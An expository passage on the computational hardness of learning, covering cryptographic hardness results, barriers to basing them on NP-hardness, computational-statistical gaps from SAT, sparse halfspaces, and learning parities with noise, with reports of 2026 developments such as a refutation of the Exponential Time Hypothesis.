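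The class built from RSA in this way has VC dimension 1. To shatter two inputs, a class needs one concept that labels both inputs 1 and another that labels the first input 1 and the second 0. But each input contains N and e, which determine the concept, so at most one concept labels any given input 1. A learner with unlimited time could factor N after one example from Eve.

In the 1994 full version, Kearns and Valiant give similar constructions from two other problems, factoring Blum integers (products of two primes that both leave remainder 3 on division by 4) and recognising quadratic residues (squares modulo N). In the second construction, Eve can make positive examples by squaring random numbers, but to make negative ones she needs a suitable non-square, which she has no sure way of recognising. She therefore picks a candidate that is a non-square with probability 1/2 and multiplies random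 squares by it. If the candidate is a square, the learner trains on mislabelled data, so she tests the resulting hypothesis and starts again if it does badly.

If any one of the three problems is hard, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing on

- Boolean formulas of polynomial size;
- deterministic finite automata, machines that read the input one symbol at a time and remember only which of a limited number of states they are in;
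- threshold circuits of a certain constant depth, whose gates output 1 when at least some number t of their inputs are 1.

Kearns and Valiant regard the threshold circuits as simplified neural networks. The theorem for automata builds on work by Pitt and Warmuth, who showed that a weak learner for automata would yield one for formulas.

The theorem for automata assumes that the learner receives random examples. If the learner can ask for the label of any string it chooses, an earlier algorithm by Dana Angluin learns automata efficiently. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov proved under the same three assumptions that formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits remain hard to learn even with such questions. Their proof uses an encryption system by Naor and Yung that withstands eavesdroppers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Plain RSA would not have worked,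 because such an eavesdropper can ask about disguised versions of the ciphertext she wants to read.

### Quantum computers and new attacks

Anyone who can factor N can efficiently solve all three of Kearns and Valiant's problems, and Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Their theorems therefore apply only to learners that run on classical computers. The argument from pseudorandom functions also applies to quantum learners if efficient quantum testers cannot distinguish the family from random functions. Cryptographers expect this of some families, including some based on lattice problems.

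In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies did not name the algorithms, but they wrote that the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the older systems that those standards replace, which include RSA, but we don't know whether factoring, RSA or quadratic residues are involved. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that no one has disclosed whether the flaws only weaken the affected systems or break them. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says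 OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research did not break RSA with a 2,048-bit N.

Kearns and Valiant assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so a slower attack could matter a great deal in practice without contradicting their assumptions. For example, the best published factoring methods are much faster than exhaustive search, and users have responded by choosing longer keys. A polynomial-time attack would make the hardness proof's premise false, but it would not provide a learner for Boolean formulas.

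The results also need cryptographic assumptions of different strengths. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. In that world, all three of Kearns and Valiant's assumptions would be false, but polynomial-size circuits would still be hard to learn.

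### Why NP-hardness has not been enough

One-way functions seem to require more than P ≠ NP, because an NP-complete problem could be hard on a few instances and easy on typical ones. *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, 2008) established a barrier that explains why hardness results for improper learning usually rely on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

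A proof from P ≠ NP alone might start from SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. It would translate each formula into a circuit that turns random bits r into a labelled example (x, y). The translation would have to ensure that some small circuit labels every x correctly if the formula is satisfiable, and that no efficient hypothesis predicts the labels well if it isn't. An efficient improper learner could then tell the two cases apart. Pitt and Valiant's proof works this way, except that it only rules out hypotheses of one form.

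Applebaum and colleagues found a way to predict the labels without learning the target. Given x, they search for random bits r that make the circuit produce x, then compute the label it produces from the same r. If some function fits the labels, every r that leads to x gives the same label, so the prediction is correct. The only hard step is finding r, which means inverting the map from r to x. If that is feasible, the translation gives a way to solve SAT without a learner. If it isn't, the translation has turned SAT into a weak kind of one-way function. So a successful proof would have to derive some cryptography from NP-hardness, which nobody knows how to do.

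For direct translations like this one, the consequence is more drastic. In the simplest case, an unsatisfiable formula leads to labels that nobody can predict well, even with unlimited computing time. Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas then differ in how much randomness remains in y once x is known. Questions that compare amounts of randomness have short interactive proofs for both answers, in which an all-powerful prover convinces a polynomial-time verifier. Unsatisfiability would therefore have such proofs, and by an earlier theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of growing problem classes above NP, where each level allows one more alternation of "there exists" and "for all" in the question. If it collapsed to the second level, as it would here, the higher levels would contain nothing new, which few complexity theorists believe.

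The barrier also applies to proofs that make many queries to the learner at once, and to agnostic learning. A proof that queries the learner in a constant number of rounds, with later queries depending on earlier answers, would have a milder consequence. It would imply that any problem in NP that is hard on average yields a one-way function, which would be a major breakthrough but not absurd. Proofs with unlimited rounds remain possible, and a result by Blanc and colleagues avoids the barrier by limiting the number of examples the learner receives. Improper learning is still hard if one-way functions exist, and the barrier doesn't suggest that it is easy.

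### When the inputs must come from an efficient source

A PAC learner must handle even distributions that no efficient algorithm could sample from. One can object that this makes the task unrealistically hard. Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, argues that efficient computation can reproduce any physical process, so we may as well assume that an efficient algorithm could generate the examples, wherever they come from. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton had studied learning under this assumption, now called samplable PAC learning, in 1993.

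The objection doesn't affect the hardness results above, because uniform inputs are easy to generate and Eve produces her examples from the public key. Blum and his co-authors also proved a kind of converse. If one-way functions don't exist, every concept class is learnable from samplable inputs, provided the target is also random and the learner only has to succeed on typical targets.

For other classes, the restriction changes the answer completely. In their paper on samplability, Blanc and colleagues construct sets of inputs that efficient samplers almost entirely miss. A sampler is a circuit that turns random bits into an input, and its size s is its number of gates. A circuit of size s can store about s/n points of any set H and output only those, so the definition of an evasive set allows some exceptions. A set H is evasive if, for every sampler of size s, we can remove k points from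 H so that the sampler outputs one of the remaining points with probability below ε. The number k must be at most polynomial in s and 1/ε, while H is far larger.

A random set has this property. If each string is included in H independently with a small enough probability, any fixed distribution violates the condition with probability at most e^(−εk/6). There are only about s^(n+s) circuits of size s, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so for k of order (s log s)/ε, it is unlikely that any of them produces a distribution that violates the condition. The resulting set can still contain 2^(n/2) strings.

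Now take as the concept class all functions that are 0 outside H and arbitrary inside it. This class shatters H, so its VC dimension is the size of H, at least 2^50 (about 10^15) when n = 100. In the standard model, learning it takes exponentially many examples. Under samplable distributions, it is enough to memorise the sample and answer 0 on everything else. This learner can err only on points of H that it hasn't met. Apart from the k exceptional points, H has probability below ε. An exceptional point of probability p adds p(1 − p)^m to the expected error after m examples, which is at most 1/(em), with e the base of natural logarithms. The total is at most

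ε + k/(em),

so k/ε examples bring the expected error down to about 1.4ε. The VC dimension gives the wrong answer here because the distribution that makes learning hard, the uniform one on H, is one that no small circuit can generate. A modest increase in the sampler's size can be enough to bring the difficulty back. For any s, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that needs only polynomially many examples under samplers of size s, but exponentially many under samplers of size about s·n·log s.

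Most functions in these classes are too complex for any efficient hypothesis to compute. To get a class of polynomial-size circuits, Blanc and colleagues take a pseudorandom function family and set every function to 0 outside an evasive set H. The VC dimension is again at most n, and memorising the sample still works under samplable distributions. The same argument as before shows that the class is hard to learn in the standard model when the inputs are uniform on H, with α now at most m divided by the size of H. The argument needs one change because the tester can't efficiently draw inputs from H. The tester's advantage is an average over all choices of the m + 1 inputs, so some fixed choice does at least as well and can be built into the tester in advance. The pseudorandom family must therefore resist testers with such built-in advice.

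This second result depends on a conjecture as well as on one-way functions. The functions are efficiently computable only if H has a fast membership test, and a randomly chosen set has none. Blanc and colleagues conjecture that evasive sets with fast membership tests exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient sampler could draw almost uniformly from any set with such a test. Their evidence is that the conjecture holds when all algorithms have access to a common random function. An earlier separation by Xiao used a specially designed function, and one-way functions don't exist in that setting, so it is weak evidence about the real world. It is also unknown which quantity, in place of the VC dimension, determines how many examples a learner needs when the inputs are samplable.

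## Two classes where more examples allow faster learning

No efficient learner can learn pseudorandom functions from a polynomial number of examples. For some other classes, efficient learners fail when they get only about as many examples as the VC dimension calls for, but can succeed when the sample is larger by some polynomial factor. Such a class has a computational-statistical gap, a range of sample sizes that are enough in principle but not for any efficient learner. Blumer and colleagues suspected in 1989 that such trade-offs between sample size and computation exist.

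### Examples that contain an encrypted key

Scott Decatur, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron constructed the first such classes in 1997. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they found, for every polynomial p(n) ≥ n, a class of polynomial-size circuits that a learner with unlimited time can learn from about n/ε examples, while an efficient learner needs about p(n)/ε. Servedio (1998), in *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, obtained a wider gap with much simpler concepts. A decision list is a chain of tests such as "if x₃ then 0, else if ¬x₇ then 1, else 0". In a k-decision list, each test is an AND of at most k literals. For every k, Servedio constructs a class of k-decision lists that a learner with unlimited time can learn from about 1/ε examples, while an efficient learner needs about n^k/ε. Servedio assumes the existence of one-way permutations, which are one-way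 functions that map the set of strings of each length one-to-one onto itself.

Each concept in this class has a secret key v of m = n/2 bits. Applying a one-way permutation f repeatedly to v and taking one hard-to-predict bit at each step produces a random-looking string G(v) of N = binom(m, k) bits. An input is useful if its first half is the result of applying f to v exactly N times. Its second half then specifies a position in G(v), and the label is the bit at that position. All other inputs are useless and have the label 0.

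A learner with unlimited time needs only one useful example with label 1. It reads the example's first half, undoes f step by step until it reaches v, and knows the whole concept. An efficient learner can't undo f, so it can only collect the bits of G(v) that its examples reveal, and these don't help it predict the other bits. For m = 100 and k = 3, G(v) has 161,700 bits. At ε = 0.05, Servedio's formulas give 400 examples for the unlimited learner and about 135,000 for an efficient one, though the second formula is only guaranteed to hold for large n. The gap is nearly the largest possible for k-decision lists, because an algorithm by Ronald Rivest learns all of them efficiently from n^k/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

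Servedio used a variant of this class to study learning with many irrelevant variables, as in a text classifier where only a few words out of tens of thousands may matter. A learner is attribute-efficient if the amount of data it needs grows polynomially with the number of relevant variables and the length of the target's description, but only logarithmically with n. Servedio measures this amount by counting the learner's mistakes in the online model, where it predicts each label before seeing it. In the variant, the key is far shorter than n, but G(v) still has nearly n bits. This class has an efficient learner, and it has an attribute-efficient learner if time is unlimited, but no efficient learner for it is attribute-efficient.

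That result assumes there are one-way permutations that attackers cannot invert even with slightly more than polynomial time. It also measures the size of a concept by the length of its short key rather than its much longer decision list. Servedio left open whether the same holds when size is the length of the list. In 2025, Blanc and colleagues still named decision lists as a class with a long-conjectured gap.

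### A class built from satisfiability

Blanc and colleagues replaced the encrypted key with a logical formula, so the learner has to find a satisfying assignment instead of inverting a one-way permutation. This let them base the gap on RP ≠ NP rather than on a cryptographic assumption.

Let φ be a formula with n variables, and write each satisfying assignment as a string of n bits. If there are any, take the one that comes first in lexicographic order and encode it with an error-correcting code. The code turns n bits into cn bits, for some constant c, in such a way that a fast decoder can recover the original even if a small fraction ε* of the cn bits are wrong. The concept f_φ is defined by

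f_φ(x) = the i-th bit of the encoded assignment if x = (φ, i), and 0 for every other x.

If φ is unsatisfiable, f_φ is 0 everywhere. The concept class consists of the functions f_φ for all formulas φ with n variables.

For example, let φ = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂). Its satisfying assignments are 01 and 11, and 01 comes first. Suppose the code repeats each bit three times (a real one would be more robust). The encoded assignment is then 000111, so f_φ labels the inputs (φ, 4), (φ, 5) and (φ, 6) with 1 and all other inputs with 0.

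This class has VC dimension 1, for the same reason as the class that Kearns and Valiant built from RSA. Shattering two inputs requires two different concepts that label the first input 1, but only f_φ can label an input (φ, i) with 1.

A learner with unlimited time looks for an example with label 1. If it finds one, it reads φ from the input and searches all 2^n assignments for the first that satisfies φ, which identifies the target exactly. If it finds none, it predicts 0 on every input. This prediction has error above ε only if inputs with label 1 have probability above ε, and in that case the chance that m examples include none of them is at most e^(−εm). At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 examples are enough for any n.

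An efficient learner can memorise the inputs it has seen with label 1, then answer 1 on those and 0 on all others. It does not need to decode anything or look for a satisfying assignment. At most cn inputs have label 1, so there are at most 2^(cn) hypotheses it could output, and the bound for finite classes gives a sample size of order n/ε. For n = 1,000 and c = 4, that is about 56,000 examples.

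### From a learner to a SAT algorithm

To show that an efficient learner can't manage with far fewer examples, Blanc and colleagues turn any learner for this class into an algorithm for SAT. Suppose the learner uses m examples, runs in time T and reaches error ε*. Given a formula φ, proceed as follows:

1. Draw m random positions between 1 and cn.
2. Guess a label for the input (φ, i) at each of these positions i.
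3. Run the learner on the m inputs with the guessed labels to get a hypothesis h.
4. Evaluate h at all cn inputs (φ, 1), …, (φ, cn), and decode the resulting string into an assignment.
5. Check whether the assignment satisfies φ.

Repeat steps 2 to 5 for all 2^m possible guesses, and answer yes if any assignment passes the check.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the guesses agrees with f_φ at every position drawn. With that guess, the learner receives a sample correctly labelled by f_φ, so h probably errs on at most a fraction ε* of the cn inputs. The decoder corrects these errors and returns the satisfying assignment. If φ is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the check, so the algorithm never wrongly answers yes, as the definition of RP requires. The total time is 2^m · T, up to a polynomial factor.

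In step 4, the code lets us recover the assignment exactly from an approximately correct hypothesis. If the labels were just the bits of the assignment, a hypothesis with 5% error would yield an assignment with 5% of its variables wrong, which might well violate φ.

The guessed labels carry at most m bits about an assignment of n bits. When m is much smaller than n, the learner must get the rest from φ, which amounts to solving φ with some help from the labels. If m = O(log n), the number of possible guesses, 2^m, is polynomial in n, so an efficient learner would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, and RP would equal NP. This holds even if the learner is improper, because the algorithm uses h only to compute labels.

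Blanc and colleagues prove a similar result for online learning of the same class. A learner with unlimited time makes at most one mistake, and an efficient learner can limit its mistakes to a number proportional to n. Unless RP = NP, no efficient learner can guarantee O(log n) mistakes.

### An equivalence with RP = NP

The class built from SAT also completes an observation by Pitt and Valiant. A class is NP-enumerable if an efficient procedure with an oracle for some NP problem can turn strings into circuits for the concepts, with every concept coming from some string. Most classes in common use are NP-enumerable, and so is this one. The procedure finds the first satisfying assignment by binary search, using about n oracle queries to check whether one exists among the first k strings for various k, and then writes f_φ as a small decision tree.

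Pitt and Valiant noted that if RP = NP, ERM is efficient for every NP-enumerable class, so an efficient learner needs only O(d) examples, where d is the VC dimension. If RP ≠ NP, the NP-enumerable class built from SAT has VC dimension 1, but no efficient learner succeeds on it even with O(log n) examples. So RP = NP if and only if every NP-enumerable class is efficiently learnable from O(d) examples.

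The equivalence concerns learning from few examples. It doesn't show that RP ≠ NP makes any class hard to learn from polynomially many examples, and the class built from SAT is easy to learn from that many. Proving the stronger result would encounter the barrier of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao.

The reduction of Blanc and colleagues is of a type the barrier covers, except that it works only for learners that use few examples. Applebaum and his co-authors consider reductions that give the learner a source from which it can draw as many labelled examples as it likes. We can put the guessing in this form by setting up many sources, each of which labels the positions at random. These random labellings need not belong to the class, so a learner that drew many examples from one source would not be guaranteed to do well. But if the learner draws only m examples and there are somewhat more than 2^m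 sources, the labels it gets from at least one source will probably match f_φ by chance. A polynomial number of sources is enough when m is of order log n, but for much larger m such a match is too rare and the proof fails.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

RP ≠ NP implies only that SAT takes more than polynomial time, so it gives a logarithmic lower bound on the number of examples. Blanc and colleagues derived a much sharper gap from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), introduced by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi in 1999, which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn). From the version for randomised algorithms, they concluded that for some constant δ > 0, every learner with at most δn examples takes time 2^(Ω(n)), which is exponential in n. The memorising learner runs in polynomial time with O(n) examples,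 so if this version of ETH holds, multiplying the sample size by a constant cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial.

ETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation found by one of its models, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later came Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. Both companies have proofs checked in the Lean proof language. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, the algorithm decides k-SAT, where each clause has at most k literals, in time

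2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

up to a factor polynomial in the size of the formula. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirms is still subexponential. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

These algorithms are deterministic, so the randomised version of ETH is also false. The sharp result about learning therefore rests on a false premise. The result that assumes RP ≠ NP is unaffected, because the new running time is still far more than polynomial. The paper by Blanc and colleagues predates the refutation, and the consequences that follow here are inferred from its formal theorem.

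For the class built from 3-SAT, the sharp conclusion is itself false. A learner that has seen one example with label 1 no longer needs to search all 2^n assignments. It can use the new algorithm to check whether φ has a satisfying assignment with x₁ = 0, set x₁ to 0 if it does and to 1 if it doesn't, and then fix the other variables one by one in the same way. After n checks, it has the first satisfying assignment. This learner still needs only a constant number of examples, and its running time grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ > 0.

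Now suppose the fastest randomised algorithm for 3-SAT takes time 2^(g(n)). The reduction turns a learner with m examples and time T into an algorithm that takes time about 2^m · T, so m + log₂ T must be at least g(n), up to a term of order log n. For an efficient learner, log₂ T is itself only of order log n. It therefore needs at least on the order of g(n) examples, provided g(n) grows faster than log n. How large a gap the theorem can establish depends on how hard 3-SAT really is:

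| Assumption about 3-SAT | Status | Examples an efficient learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| It takes more than polynomial time (RP ≠ NP) | open, widely believed | more than any constant multiple of log n |
| It takes time 2^(n^γ) for some γ between 0 and 1 | open | at least on the order of n^γ |
| It takes time 2^(n/log n) | open | at least on the order of n/log n |
| It takes time 2^(δn) for some δ > 0 (ETH) | refuted | would have been on the order of n |

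Because of the new algorithm, this reduction cannot prove a lower bound above the order of n log log n/√log n. The memorising learner uses on the order of n examples. It is not known whether an efficient learner could use slightly fewer, but a gap between a constant and almost n is still possible.

The algorithm makes no difference for formulas of any realistic size. Even for a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the expression gives hardly any saving even before the unknown constant is included. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

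To get gaps larger than n as well, Blanc and colleagues replace SAT with an NP problem whose certificates have p(n) bits, where p can be any polynomial. The VC dimension is still 1, but the memorising learner now needs on the order of p(n) examples. To show that this many examples are necessary, they assume that some problem solvable in nondeterministic time p(n) (an algorithm can check a certificate in that time) takes randomised time 2^(Ω(p(n))). This means, in effect, that trying every certificate is about the best one can do.

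That assumption fails too. Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity, reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that multitape Turing machines can simulate nondeterministic time T in deterministic time

2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √log T)).

With T = p(n), the exponent grows more slowly than p(n) for every polynomial p, but only slightly. Ignoring the constant, (log log T)³/√log T doesn't fall below 1 until T has more than 600 million binary digits.

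The simulation is compatible with a slightly weaker assumption, that some problem of this kind takes randomised time 2^(p(n)/log p(n)). The formal theorem then implies that an efficient learner would need at least on the order of p(n)/log p(n) examples. Since p can be any polynomial, gaps of any polynomial size remain possible. The refutation only prevents this argument from showing that the lower bound is within a constant factor of the number of examples the memorising learner uses.

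The same applies to a variant of the class that Blanc and colleagues designed for uniformly random inputs. The original class is trivial on such inputs, because almost all of them have label 0. In the variant, every input reveals one bit of the encoded certificate, and the formula no longer appears in the input. The VC dimension can be as large as n, so a gap appears only when p(n) is much larger than n. Blanc and colleagues describe a class that can be learned from O(n) examples in principle, but for which an efficient learner needs on the order of n^100. Under the weaker assumption, the efficient learner's requirement becomes n^100/log n.

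Fortnow points out that the new algorithm gives no new results for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. The new algorithm is much slower than that.

### Halfspaces on sparse inputs

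In *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013), Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz found a gap in a class that people might use to make predictions, unlike the class of encoded satisfying assignments. The concepts are halfspaces, and the inputs are vectors of length n whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, with at most three nonzero entries. Such inputs arise when there are very many possible features but each case has only a few. For example, a system that picks an advertisement to match a search query might have one feature for each word in the language, while the query contains only three words.

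Halfspaces on sparse inputs have VC dimension n + 1, as halfspaces do in general. Linear programming still handles the realizable case, so the gap between the examples needed in principle and those needed for efficient learning appears only in agnostic learning, where about n/ε² examples are enough in principle. A large enough sample makes efficient agnostic learning possible on sparse inputs, but there is strong evidence that no polynomial number of examples does so on arbitrary inputs.

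The simplest way to use such a sample is again to memorise. There are only about 4n³/3 possible inputs, so the learner can store the most common label for each in a table, without using the fact that the target is a halfspace. The VC dimension of the class of all such tables equals the number of inputs, so the learner needs on the order of n³/ε² examples.

Daniely and colleagues reduce this to about n²/ε² by using some of the halfspace's structure. One kind of input has just two non-zero entries, +1 at position i and −1 at position j. It could represent a match between players i and j, with the label predicting who wins. A halfspace gives this input the label sign(wᵢ − wⱼ + b). These labels form an n × n table with a row for each i and a column for each j. If the positions are sorted from the largest weight to the smallest, wⱼ decreases along each row, so the label changes at most once, from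 −1 to +1. The point where it changes never moves to the left from one row to the next, so the table looks like a staircase. The learner doesn't need to know this order, because an earlier method by Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz efficiently learns tables with a simple enough matrix structure, and staircases have that structure in any order of the rows and columns. The other kinds of input with at most two non-zero entries work similarly, and about n·log³n/ε² examples are enough for all of them together.

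For inputs with three non-zero entries, the learner groups the examples by the position and sign of the first non-zero entry. Within each group, that entry adds the same amount to w·x, so it only shifts the offset and leaves a problem with two non-zero entries. There are about 2n groups, which brings the total to about n²·log³n/ε² examples. The extra factor of n comes from treating the groups separately, although the same weights apply to all of them.

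### Refuting random formulas with a learner

The lower bound depends on an assumption about random 3-CNF formulas. For a large enough constant Δ, a formula of Δn random clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable, but this may be hard to prove for a particular formula. A refutation algorithm must output "typical" on most random formulas, but if some assignment satisfies all or nearly all of the clauses, it must output "exceptional" with probability at least 3/4. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can do this when the number of clauses is proportional to n. More clauses make the task easier because they give more evidence of a contradiction. The best algorithm that Daniely and colleagues cite needs on the order of n^1.5 clauses, so they also consider the stronger conjecture that no efficient algorithm succeeds with substantially fewer.

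They use majority clauses, which are true when at least two of their three literals are true. Variables take the values +1 and −1, and −x is the negation of x. Feige had shown that if his conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can tell random majority formulas from those where some assignment satisfies nearly three quarters of the clauses. In a random formula with enough clauses, no assignment satisfies many more than half of them.

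Each clause becomes one labelled example. With six variables, the majority clause on −x₂, x₃ and x₆ becomes the vector (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1) with label +1. A coin flip then determines whether all the signs are reversed, which would give (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1) with label −1. An assignment ψ corresponds to the halfspace with weights ψ and offset 0. For the first vector x, ψ·x is −ψ₂ + ψ₃ + ψ₆, which is positive exactly when at least two of the three literals are true. So the halfspace labels the example correctly if and only if ψ satisfies the clause, whether or not the signs were reversed.

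Now suppose that an efficient learner needs only Kn examples to come within 0.01 of the best halfspace, for some constant K. Take a majority formula with more than 100Kn clauses, turn all of them into examples, and give the learner a random 1% of these. Then measure the error of its hypothesis h on the whole set:

- If some assignment satisfies at least 74% of the clauses, the corresponding halfspace has error at most 26%. With probability at least 3/4, h has error at most 27%.
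- If the formula is random, the learner has seen at most 1% of the clauses. Because of the coin flips, the labels of the others are random bits that have nothing to do with the inputs or with h. So h gets about half of them wrong, and its error on the whole set is almost certainly above 48%.

An algorithm can therefore tell the two cases apart by answering "exceptional" when the error is at most 3/8 and "typical" otherwise, which contradicts Feige's conjecture. If the stronger conjecture holds, the same argument with n^(1+μ) clauses, for μ below 1/2, rules out efficient learning from n^(1+μ)/ε² examples. This covers sample sizes up to about n^1.499/ε².

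The argument would not need random formulas if the learner were proper. A proper learner has to output a halfspace, and if no assignment satisfies enough clauses, every halfspace with weights ±1 has a large error. Daniely and colleagues note that efficient proper learning of this subclass is impossible unless NP = RP. An improper learner could instead memorise the labels of the clauses it has seen, so the proof requires that it hasn't seen most of them. Like the reduction from SAT, the proof therefore depends on the limit on the number of examples.

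The table compares the sample sizes for n = 10,000 features and ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and using natural logarithms.

| Sample size | Number of examples | What is possible |
|---|---|---|
| n/ε² | 4 million | learning with unlimited time |
| n^1.499/ε² | 400 million | still no efficient learner, if the stronger conjecture holds |
| n²·log³n/ε² | 3 × 10^13 | efficient learning by the staircase method |
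| 4n³/(3ε²) | 5 × 10^14 | efficient learning by memorising |

Refuting ETH would not refute either conjecture, because both concern only polynomial-time algorithms. But both are assumptions about typical random formulas, so they are stronger than RP ≠ NP. Blanc and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker assumption than Daniely and colleagues, who study a more natural class.

Daniely and colleagues conjectured that about n^1.5/ε² examples are enough for an efficient learner, which would nearly match their lower bound. When each input has at most two non-zero entries, n·log³n/ε² examples are enough for an efficient learner, which is close to the roughly n/ε² that any learner needs even with unlimited time.

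## Linear equations with noise

Feige's conjecture concerns random logical formulas, but most of the evidence that halfspaces and single neurons are hard to learn comes from the problem of solving a random system of linear equations when some of the right-hand sides are slightly wrong.

### Parities

A parity function on n bits outputs the sum modulo 2 of the bits in a hidden set S. There are 2^n parities, so their VC dimension is at most n. They shatter the n inputs that contain a single 1, because the input with its 1 in position i has label 1 exactly when i is in S, and S can be any set of positions. The VC dimension is therefore exactly n.

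A k-sparse parity uses only k of the n variables. There are fewer than n^k such parities, so their VC dimension is at most k·log₂ n. This bound is nearly tight. Split the variables into k roughly equal blocks and number the variables within each block in binary. For each block and each digit position, take the input with 1s at exactly those variables in the block whose number has a 1 in that position. A parity that uses one variable from each block labels these inputs with the binary digits of its variables' numbers. Some choice of variables gives every combination of digits, so sparse parities shatter about k·log₂(n/k) points. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, the VC dimension is between 24 and 27.

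When the labels are correct, a learner can find S with school algebra. Let s₁, …, sₙ be unknown bits, with sᵢ = 1 if i is in S. Each example is then one linear equation modulo 2. Suppose n = 4 and the learner sees

- 1100 with label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1;
- 0110 with label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1;
- 0011 with label 0, so s₃ + s₄ = 0;
- 1011 with label 1, so s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1.

Adding the last two equations cancels s₃ and s₄ and leaves s₁ = 1. The first equation then gives s₂ = 0, the second s₃ = 1 and the third s₄ = 1. Gaussian elimination does this systematically in about n³ steps. With uniformly random inputs, n + 10 examples determine S with probability above 99.9%, so learning a parity on 1,000 bits takes 1,010 examples and about a billion operations on single bits.

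Now flip the third label from 0 to 1. The last two equations give s₁ = 0, and the others then give s₂ = 1, s₃ = 0 and s₄ = 1. This solution fits all four examples, but three of its four bits are wrong. It is also useless for prediction, since any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. (Take a bit that belongs to one set and not the other. Changing it changes one parity and leaves the other alone, so the inputs pair off into one where they agree and one where they disagree.)

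Extra examples would reveal that something is wrong, because the equations would contradict one another, but not which labels to blame. Elimination also makes the noise worse. If noise flips each label independently with probability η, the sum of t labels is correct with probability only

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^t / 2.

At η = 0.1, a sum of 50 labels is correct with probability 0.500007. The learner could instead pick n examples, hope that all their labels are clean, and start again if they aren't. For n = 100, this takes about a hundred thousand attempts. For n = 1,000, the chance that all the labels are clean is about 2 × 10^(−46).

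### What noise does to the sample size and the running time

The number of examples needed in principle hardly changes. With uniform inputs, the true parity disagrees with a fraction η of the noisy labels, and every other parity disagrees with about half. A standard bound on sampling error, summed over all N candidate parities, shows that

8·ln(N/δ) / (1 − 2η)²

examples are enough for the true one to make the fewest mistakes. For n = 1,000, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 8,700 examples. ERM would find the answer, but it would have to compare 10^301 parities.

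Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method in 2000. It still adds equations together, but as few as possible. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Divide the n positions into a blocks of n/a bits each.
2. Sort the examples into groups that agree on the first block. In each group, add one chosen example to all the others and then discard it. The first block of every remaining example is now zero.
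3. Do the same for every other block except the last.
4. Each surviving example is a sum of 2^(a−1) original ones and involves only the last n/a unknowns. Try all values of these unknowns and keep the one that fits best.

Ordinary elimination adds up about n/2 equations to isolate an unknown. With a equal to half of log₂ n, this method adds up only about √n/2, so the resulting equation is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The learner discards an example from each of 2^(n/a) groups, which makes both the running time and the sample size 2^(O(n/log n)).

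| n = 1,000, η = 0.1 | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Try every parity | about 8,700 | 10^301 parities |
| Repeat Gaussian elimination until the labels are clean | about 8,700 | more than 10^46 attempts |
| Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, with eight blocks | about 3 × 10^38 | several passes over the examples |

Vadim Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that n^(1+γ) examples are enough, for any fixed γ > 0, if the learner can take time 2^(O(n/log log n)). The learner first adds up random small groups of examples to produce as many as the method needs. Nobody has improved either bound asymptotically since, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). That paper gives the first subexponential algorithm for a related task, certifying that no parity fits a given system of random equations well. The refutation of ETH doesn't help with the main problem, because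 even if a translation into 3-SAT needed only n variables, the new SAT algorithm would be slower than the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

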